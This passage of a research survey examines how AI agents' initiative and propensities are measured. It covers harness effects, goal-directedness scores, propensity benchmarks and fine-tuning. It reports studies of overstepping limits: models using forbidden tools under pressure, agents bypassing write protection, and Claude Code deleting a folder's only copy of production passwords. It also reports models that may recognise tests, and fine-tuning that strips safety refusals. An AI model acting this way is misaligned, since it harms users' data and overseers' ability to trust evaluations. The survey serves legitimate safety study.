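Liu and Han found much smaller effects when they compared three harnesses built for everyday coding: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent gives a model only a command line, while the other two add longer system prompts and tools for searching and editing files. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs to see how much results varied when the harness stayed the same. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median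 of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Four models also attempted a larger set of 447 tasks, and eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 percentage points.

There were exceptions, and no harness was best for every model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue responses that hit a length limit. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

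These results are compatible with *PaperBench*'s larger gains for o1. All three coding harnesses are products whose makers want models to finish repairs, so models may have shown little passivity for a change of harness to remove. The *PaperBench* harness allowed models to quit, and many of them quit.

Other comparisons have found larger gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Claw-SWE-Bench (2026)* ran three models in seven harnesses, with three runs of 350 tasks for each combination, and still found substantial differences. The Hermes Agent harness had the highest average score with all three models.

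The adapter that connects a harness to a test can matter more than the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model was a poor agent, when the adapter was at fault. They also cite evidence that models fine-tuned on examples from one harness can lose as much as 29 points in another. A developer's own score may therefore poorly predict the results of people who download the weights and use a different harness.

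Tools can also make a model look more skilled than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

### Scale and initiative

If passivity were mainly a symptom of low ability, larger models should take more initiative. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models a database of hospital patients, wearable-device readings or company accounts, and no question to answer. A typical prompt asked a model to start analysing a particular user. The model could query the data and run code for as long as it chose, then had to report its findings. The researchers scored these against 2,058 facts that experts had confirmed could be inferred from the data.

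Among the Qwen2.5 models, which had no explicit training as agents, a tenfold increase in parameters improved accuracy by less than 3%, and smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones. Models from the next two generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, explored for more rounds on two of the databases and reached higher accuracy on the third, despite activating only 3 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training that emphasised reasoning and agentic skill. That is plausible, but the generations also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agentic training.

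*ProactiveBench (2026)* also found no relationship between size and initiative, in this case among models that handle images. In its test scenes, something obscured the answer, and a model could do better by suggesting a step to reveal it than by guessing. InternVL3 with 1 billion parameters was more accurate than the version with 8 billion. On one set of images, models scored 8.2% on average when the view was obscured and 98.3% when it was clear, so they could recognise the objects but seldom got a clear view of them.

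The prompt had a much larger effect than scale in *Hunt Instead of Wait*. Without explicit questions, Qwen3-Next's average accuracy was 28.3% when Liu and colleagues scored its final report and 32.6% when they scored its notes along the way. When they turned each fact on the checklist into a question, its average rose to 43.2%. On company accounts, the questions raised its accuracy to 70.6%, from 31.1% for the report and 45.6% for the notes. On the data from wearable devices, it did slightly worse with the questions.

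Some of that gain may not be due to initiative. The questions told the model which facts the researchers would look for. Without them, it could have spent its time on true and useful findings that were not on the checklist. The researchers got more direct evidence by examining 206 errors by various models. Insufficient exploration caused 58% of the errors. The model either looked in too few places, often after stopping too soon, or did not follow up on what it found.

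The effect of more reasoning on exploration and persistence seems to depend on the model and the task. With a larger reasoning budget, Qwen3-Next explored less, averaging 12 rounds on the company accounts instead of 28. Its final reports became more accurate, but its notes along the way became less accurate. OpenAI, however, advises developers that higher reasoning effort can help GPT-6.2 persist through the final checks on long tasks.

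### The autonomy that agents use in practice

In tests like these, researchers choose the prompt and let the model work alone. In ordinary use, people also decide how much freedom to give it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in millions of interactions with Claude. In Claude Code sessions, it measured how long the model worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

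Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Its main evidence was that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined their length, it would have jumped when a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

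The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it may seem, because better models could also produce a gradual increase if users need months to learn what a new model can do. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Anthropic acknowledged that turn length is an imperfect measure, since a better model may finish the same work sooner.

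METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic also compared its own figures with this estimate. The comparison cannot be used to measure the overhang, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the model spent working. METR's tests also involved no human interaction or real consequences.

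Anthropic's data help explain why a capable agent stops. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It also stopped to clarify a request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Claude classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic could only partly check the classifications. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, so some of this passivity is deliberate.

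Some of a model's passivity also comes from the product and its users. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The same model could therefore seem much more autonomous to an experienced user than to a new one.

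## How is a model's tendency to act measured, and does the result survive release?

The share of tasks a model attempts (t) and the share of attempts that succeed (c) only partly separate its tendency to act from its skill, because they don't account for how much work the model puts into each attempt. If a model opens one file, guesses the cause of a bug and writes a poor repair, that counts as a failed attempt and lowers c, even if the model could have fixed the bug by reading two more files.

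### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes half-hearted attempts into account. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

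R_actual is the model's average result on a task, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get by making full use of its skills. A goal-directedness score of 1 means that the model made full use of its skills, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, if a model builds a tower 17 cm high, but would build one of 15 cm by acting at random and one of 18 cm by making full use of its skills, its score is two thirds. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its limited skills.

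Finding R_full is the hard part. In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can with two blocks from a set of three, four or five, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

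Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder with the same errors, which added a randomly drawn error to each block's true height and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations gave R_full, and towers of two randomly chosen blocks gave R_random.

In another task, the model had to divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. This required only thought. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced some of its actions with random ones and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version also hid the heights, so the model had to measure the blocks first. For each task, the researchers tested each component skill separately and simulated a model that used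 all of them fully.

The tests ran each of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each task and number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Most models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

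More skilled models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but they still fell short of what its skills allowed.

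Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, object that measures based only on behaviour can make a lack of skill look like a lack of purpose, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to succeed. The formula corrects for the skills that the separate tests cover, but not for skill at combining them, which Wang and colleagues counted as a capability in its own right. A model that could do every step but not put the steps in order would therefore look unmotivated.

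Everitt and colleagues accept that their method assumes the model understands how the steps fit together. They read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right idea, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether long conversations explained the poor results, they led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they ran the whole task themselves, so conversation length is not the full explanation. But the researchers were supplying the plan, so the earlier results could reflect weak planning as well as weak effort.

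Arghal and colleagues looked inside a model to separate these explanations. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a maze one square at a time, with the whole maze in view. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, as expected if skill were the limit. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, which looks more like distraction than a lack of skill or effort.

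The researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. If a wrong move matches an error in the map, the model has misjudged its position and is not necessarily holding back. The method requires access to the weights, which an open release provides. The study covered only one model on one kind of puzzle.

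### Tendencies that can be too strong

In Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model that uses more of its skill does better. Other tendencies, such as risk aversion, can be too strong or too weak, and the band model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allows for both. One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the right choice. An overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The band for this question runs from L = −3 to U = 1, where higher numbers mean more risk aversion.

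The full equation for the chance of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, σ is the S-shaped function described earlier, and r is half the width of the band. The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, so the curve is steeper when the band is narrower. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the curve peak at exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and its value is close to 0.5 at each limit. For the gambling question, with a = 1, a model with θ = −1 always succeeds, a model with θ = 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model with θ = 3 succeeds about 4% of the time.

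To estimate θ, the researchers prepared about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, avoiding company and answering beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so wrong answers should mostly reflect the tendency. The estimate is the value of θ that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

The tests covered ten models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers), together with GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered without a system prompt and then with seven prompts meant to move it to points between −3 and +3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the intended and measured values was at least 0.9. The prompts worked less well on a few models, such as Nemotron on introversion, where the correlation was 0.12.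 Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, scoring −2.79, but a system prompt could change that score substantially.

The researchers then tested whether the estimates helped predict results on other tasks by training a classifier to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would get right. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage, so a model that answers beyond its knowledge would get them wrong. Using only the skills each question demanded, the classifier ranked a random success above a random failure 67.6% of the time on average. Adding the band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised this to 69.4%.

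The gain was a similar 1.9 points on six existing tests that the classifier had not seen in training, and it held for 10 of 12 models. When the classifier had already seen questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Tendencies therefore add some information about unfamiliar tasks, but the predictions still depend mostly on skill demands.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to the need for achievement. Like the first study, it does not cover acting unasked or giving up early. The bands are also rough. A language model wrote each question for an intended band, and a second model judged the band without seeing the intended one. The second model chose the same upper and lower limits for 30.5% of the questions, and both its limits were within one level of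 the intended ones for 83.2%, on a scale with only seven levels.

### How far pressure and obstacles move the rate

Many tests of propensity measure whether a model will break a rule to finish its work. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to take skill out of the comparison by giving models two tools that achieve the same result, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions name the dangerous tool, warn against it and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model has to keep trying, give up or break the rule. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool.

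In the unpressured version, the model receives only the task, while in the pressured version it may also receive up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, money or its own replacement. The table shows results for six of the twelve models. The last column shows results from repeating the pressured test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool but the same warnings.

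| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look almost equally safe without pressure but are 67 percentage points apart with it. Part of the increase in rule-breaking under pressure may come from longer runs, because a model has one round to break the rule in an unpressured run and up to thirteen in a pressured run. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had an independent 3.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, it would use it in about 39% of scenarios over thirteen rounds even if the pressure messages had no effect. Its actual rate was twice that, so the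 messages probably mattered, but the table may overstate their effect.

Ignorance of the rule does not explain the results. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, more than 99% of the answers were no. General skill also explains little, since the correlation between how often a model used the forbidden tool and its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard was only about 0.10.

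*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found much lower rates when models were given ordinary-looking office and engineering work. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

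Blocking the official procedure raised the shortcut rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Permitting the shortcut added 6.2 points, and making the rules vague added 4.8. Telling the model that the stakes were critical did not change the rate. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on three tasks, the blocked version produced the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, and a reminder of the policy reduced that to 4 of 18.

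*PropensityBench* blocks the safe route in every run, so even its runs without added pressure contain the kind of obstacle that had the largest effect in *Instrumental Choices*. A low rate in a test where the proper route works may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do when it gets stuck, which is common in long tasks.

Neither *PropensityBench* nor *Instrumental Choices* shows whether a model is an agent. In both, the researchers supplied a task and tools and measured how often the model used a forbidden method, so a model that did nothing would score 0%. In *PropensityBench*, GPT-4o abandoned the task in about half of the rounds under pressure, which counts as safe behaviour there but would count as passivity in a test of persistence. When a budget procedure was blocked in *Instrumental Choices*, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and left the task unfinished. That was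 the right response, and it is evidence that the model respects limits, but not that it was unable to go further.

### Acting without being asked

A language model runs only when a program calls it, so it cannot literally start work by itself, but once called it can do more than the user requested. The most direct test of this is one of three scenarios in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from public software projects, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from that point on. In this scenario, the user only asks questions, such as "why is this slow?", so an agent that does anything beyond reading files has acted without being asked.

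Of the three models that Lim and Neo tested, Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. Another scenario write-protected the file an agent needed to change, to test whether it would continue past an obstacle. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the protection most often. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

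About seven in ten sessions scored 1 on a general 1-to-10 scale of overreach, and the models' averages ranged only from 1.38 to 1.53. Scores depended more on the scenario than on the model. A single average would therefore have hidden the tendency that distinguished Kimi K3.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related tendency to do the requested job and then go beyond it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish, some project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. This is not a pure test of whether a model waits for instructions, because the user had asked for action, but the agent made the extra deletions on its own initiative.

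Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that statement from the same scenarios. A careful tester who states the limits clearly can therefore miss the tendency.

The harness also had a large effect. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. Within a single harness, rates differed between models by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

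In a different kind of test, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times for ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves a project in every run. One o3 run invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies and wrote a simulation to test it, although it could not run code. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs examining its own nature.

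The set-up required the behaviour that Szeider calls spontaneous. The system prompt told the models that they "must proactively choose what to explore", and the harness called them again as soon as they finished a response. The results show what the models choose when they have to continue, and that at least two of them can set themselves a goal and pursue it over several steps. They do not show that any would have kept going if free to stop.

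### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it does in ordinary use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models behaved differently depending on whether they inferred that they were being tested. The direction of the resulting error in claims about agency is hard to predict. A model that infers it may be in a safety test might hold back and look more passive than it is, while one that infers it may be in a skills test might persist longer than usual.

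Researchers can check what a model writes for signs that it suspects a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, a search of the transcripts from 1,680 runs found 11 clear cases. The models avoided the shortcut in ten of them, and in the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that it might be in a staged test but took the shortcut anyway. Lim and Neo found no outright statement of suspicion in 900 audits and five uncertain cases, compared with one in 100 real sessions.

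Those counts miss any suspicion that a model does not state, so Lim and Neo also tested realism directly. They asked a language model to compare each transcript with real ones and pick the more realistic. It picked their continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions they came from 43% of the time, and scenarios that a language model had written from scratch 29% of the time. Starting from a real session seems to remove most of the visible signs of a test, which makes their finding about Kimi K3 more likely to hold in practice.

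### What remains after release

Each rate above describes one set of weights, with one prompt, in one harness. Users who train a released model further may change its tendencies without meaning to.

The clearest evidence concerns the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests that it had previously refused. Training on popular, harmless sets of instructions also weakened refusals, though by less. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better summaries may therefore make it refuse harmful requests less often, and will not find out unless they repeat the safety tests.

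The evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's initiative is less direct than the evidence that it changes refusal. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to answer badly, and fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to undo most of that habit. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, has described the model as excessively proactive and, according to Lim and Neo, suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. If so, training meant to improve a skill also changed how readily the model acts, but there is no published comparison of the model before and after that training. Everitt and colleagues left fine-tuning for goal-directedness to future work, but pointed out that a convenient measure of it would give developers something to train towards.

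Developers can watch for such changes in models they host. Anthropic and OpenAI found several of their cases of overreach by monitoring large amounts of internal use. Lim and Neo note that many open-weight models have no such monitoring, and independent researchers cannot see the companies' data. Once people have downloaded and modified the weights, nobody has a full record of how often the resulting models act unasked.

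Results about capability last longer after release than results about propensity. If a tester gets a model to repair 60% of a set of bugs, anyone with the same weights, prompt and harness can expect to do about as well, and better prompts or further training can only raise the best achievable result. If a tester finds that a model acts unasked in 2% of sessions, a new system prompt or a small amount of training could raise or lower that rate. The 2% figure would then apply only to copies that people run as the tester did.

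## How far can training turn a passive model into an agent?

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it on the kinds of tasks it fails. Researchers have repeatedly used such training to turn models that completed few agentic tasks into competent agents. Each result gives a lower bound on F(B), the best score achievable with training that costs at most B. For a single model, these bounds can vary widely with who did the training, when, and with what data.

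### The usual recipe

Most projects start by collecting records of successful multi-step work by a stronger model, called the teacher. They train the weaker model to reproduce those records, then let it attempt tasks itself and reward the attempts that succeed. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail for software repair.

Four public collections, SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, supplied the starting set of nearly 28,000 tasks. Each task consists of a code repository, a description of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests that a correct repair must pass. Two open-weight teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task 3 to 12 times, using a harness that let them run commands, edit files and submit a finished repair.

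Song and colleagues kept only the successful runs and removed the longest ones. They also dropped tasks that the teachers always solved or never solved. Without this difficulty filter, the trained model scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 57.8%.

In the supervised stage, the weaker model learned from about 60,000 examples to predict the teachers' reasoning and commands, step by step. It was not trained to predict the computer's output after each command, because an agent has to choose commands, not guess what they will print.

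In the reinforcement learning stage, the model made four attempts at each task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the repair passed every test and 0 otherwise. As in the method Cai and colleagues described, the model learned nothing from a task if all four attempts failed.

Training usually starts with imitating a teacher model because reinforcement learning has little to learn from when every attempt at a task fails. With four attempts at each task, a model that has a 6% chance of success per attempt would fail every time on about 78% of tasks. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested reinforcement learning with and without imitation first. As released, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 5.3% of a sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this to 1.0%. Supervised training on nearly 10,000 of the teacher's runs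 instead raised it to 23.7%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 35.7%.

### One model from 6% to 61%

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, in late 2024. Song and colleagues list the SWE-bench Verified scores below for the released model and for versions that various groups later trained from its instruction-tuned form. One of these versions, SWE-agent-LM-32B, comes from the SWE-smith project.

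| Year | Model | Further training | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | OpenHands | 6.2% |
| 2024 | SWE-Gym-32B | Supervised | OpenHands | 20.6% |
| 2025 | R2E-Gym-32B | Supervised | R2E-Gym | 34.4% |
| 2025 | SWE-agent-LM-32B | Supervised | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| 2026 | SWE-Master-32B-SFT | Supervised | R2E-Gym | 57.8% |
| 2026 | SWE-Master-32B-RL | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | R2E-Gym | 61.4% |

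Every group started from the same model. An estimate of F(B) based on the SWE-Gym result in 2024 would have been about 21%, a third of what another group achieved by 2026. That later score is close to the 62.4% that OpenAI reported for the larger gpt-oss-120b. It would have been fair to describe Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as "not an agent" when it was released, but that description would have been a poor predictor of how well it could perform after further training.

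The projects used different harnesses, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The released model scored 9.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 6.2% in OpenHands, and trained versions may be more sensitive to the choice of harness. But R2E-Gym-32B and the SWE-Master models ran in closely related harnesses, and the supervised version of SWE-Master still scored 23 points higher than R2E-Gym-32B. Song and colleagues also varied the number of training examples and found that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number, beginning to level off at about 48,000 examples.

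Better teacher models probably account for some of the rise. MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 came out about a year after Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so nobody could have followed the SWE-Master recipe when Alibaba released the weights. A budget B should therefore specify a date as well as a size. A developer testing a model before an open release can use only the teachers and data available then, but later users can train the same weights with better ones.

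The harness can add to the gain from training. When Song and colleagues had the final model attempt each issue eight times and used another model to pick the most promising repair, the score rose to 70.8%. It would have reached 76.2% if a correct repair had been picked whenever there was one. Training on 60,000 examples from stronger models probably taught Qwen2.5-Coder some new skills as well as bringing out latent ones, but F(B) counts both.

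### Solving the issue without submitting it

Some failures during training came from the model's habits. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of its runs reached a limit on time, text or rounds before it submitted a repair, and earned no reward. Song and colleagues later tested the code left by these runs and found that the repair worked in about 24% of them. In most of those with working repairs, the model had kept writing and rerunning its own tests instead of submitting, or had written tests so strict that its own repair could not pass them.

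These runs made up just under 5% of the total (24% of 20%). The original scoring would have counted them all as inability to fix the code. The model had already learned from the teachers, so the result does not show how often the released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed an issue without submitting the repair. A test can check for this by scoring the final state of the files whether or not the model submits them.

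The missing rewards also lowered the average reward and eventually made training collapse, because the model received no credit for useful work in runs that were cut off. Song and colleagues changed the harness to submit whatever repair existed when a run reached its limit. A successful repair submitted this way earned half the normal reward, so the reward still favored finishing on time. They also told the model after each round how many rounds remained. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised the score from 57.8% to 61.4%.

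Reinforcement learning can also make a model more persistent. Song and colleagues' final model often used 120 to 140 of the 150 rounds allowed, while the version with only supervised training tended to submit earlier. Raoof and colleagues found a similar change in Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on short programming puzzles. Its average number of tool calls per run rose from 31 to 41, and phrases in which it corrected itself became 81% more common. Of 100 issues, it solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved.

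The same procedure had the opposite effect on persistence in a set of freelance-style tasks. The model took fewer rounds and made 8% fewer tool calls, and another model that compared runs from before and after training usually rated the later ones better. Some of the runs from before training had been stuck in loops of faulty commands. Rewarding success therefore makes a model persist only where persistence helps it succeed on the training tasks.

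### What a low score after training shows

Some trained models still score poorly. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, a model card from December 2025, describes an early version of the project that Raoof and colleagues later reported. The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 15,200 teacher runs and then used reinforcement learning on about 720 tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.7% to 15.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, it rose from 0.0% to 4.9%, or about four tasks.

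The result of 15.7% was far from the limit for a model this small. Around the same time, in *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of the same model on a much larger collection, including about 66,000 examples of software repair. In their harness, the official Qwen3-8B scored 8.0% to 9.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and their trained model scored 39.4%.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. OpenThoughts had used simple shell commands and bugs in C# and Java, while SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to Python software. Raoof and colleagues later measured the effect of the data by building 95 training sets, each with 10,000 teacher runs on tasks from a different source. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, keeping the teacher and training settings the same. On the sample of 100 issues, the trained models scored from 0.0%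 to 32.3%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model.

Only four of the 95 sets raised the score above 20%, and about a fifth of the 95 left it below the untrained model's score. A tester who ran one experiment with a randomly chosen set would have had about a 96% chance of finding a score of 20% or less. The two sources behind the first OpenThoughts model ranked 36th and 71st overall.

Good training data is also hard to recognise in advance. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on the tests, but models trained on its runs did worst. The programming puzzles that worked best for reinforcement learning ranked 85th of 95 as a source for supervised training. Models trained on runs with at least five rounds scored 24.7%, compared with 19.3% for a random selection containing the same amount of text. This may be because models learn to stop early from examples that stop early, though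 longer runs may also contain harder work.

Raoof and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score on the full SWE-bench Verified to 38.9% by training on 100,000 examples with a better mix of data. Two recipes ended near 39%, which is better evidence of a limit than any single run. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the score on the 100-issue sample rose from 26.3% to 39.7% as the number of training examples increased from 31,600 to 100,000, and it had not levelled off.

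The apparent gain from training in these comparisons depends on how the starting score was measured. Raoof and colleagues also ran the released Qwen3-8B in several harnesses, and its best score on SWE-bench Verified was 13.2%, compared with the 0.7% reported in the original model card. A more suitable harness might therefore have produced most of the apparent gain from 0.7% to 15.7% without any training.

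### Can a few dozen examples be enough?

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that carefully chosen examples matter more than a large number of them. They collected 60 requests from developers and researchers and wrote 18 more based on changes to popular software projects. Four doctoral students then worked with GPT-5 on each request until the task succeeded. The resulting 78 runs averaged about 42,000 tokens (fragments of text) each.

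Xiao and colleagues used these runs to train GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0% to 34.3%. They also trained separate copies of GLM-4.5 on three larger sets that other groups had published:

| Training set | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
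| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% |
| Web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Coding tasks | 10,000 | 47.8% |

Training on two of the larger sets made GLM-4.5 worse. A tester who had tried only one of those sets might have concluded that the model had no unused potential as an agent, although training on 78 other examples raised its score by 28 points.

The comparison is weak evidence that small sets are generally better. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, so a few of them can change the result a lot. Xiao and colleagues collected their examples in the same harness they used for the test, while the other sets came from elsewhere. Liu and Han cited evidence that a change of harness can lower a fine-tuned model's score by up to 29 points. All the models also had the same training settings, which may not suit both 78 examples and 10,000.

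The training examples may have resembled the test too closely. The paper illustrates its approach with a request to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of AgencyBench's ten tasks is also to build Gomoku, from basic rules to an advanced computer opponent. If that request was among the 78 training examples, some of the gain came from practising a test task.

The gains on other tests were small. Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI raised the average from 43.0% to 57.2% when the model had tools, but those averages include AgencyBench. The average of the other seven scores rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without tools, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The 78 examples may have taught GLM-4.5 how to work through one style of long request in one harness, which would be useful but is much narrower than general agency.

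Results from OpenThoughts also show that training on a few hundred examples can have mixed effects. The table combines the scores that Raoof and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B with those on the cards of two smaller-scale OpenThoughts models, *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-316* and *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-10K*. All the scores come from the same type of harness.

| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified (100 issues) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
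|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 7.5% |
| 316 | 16.3% | 13.1% |
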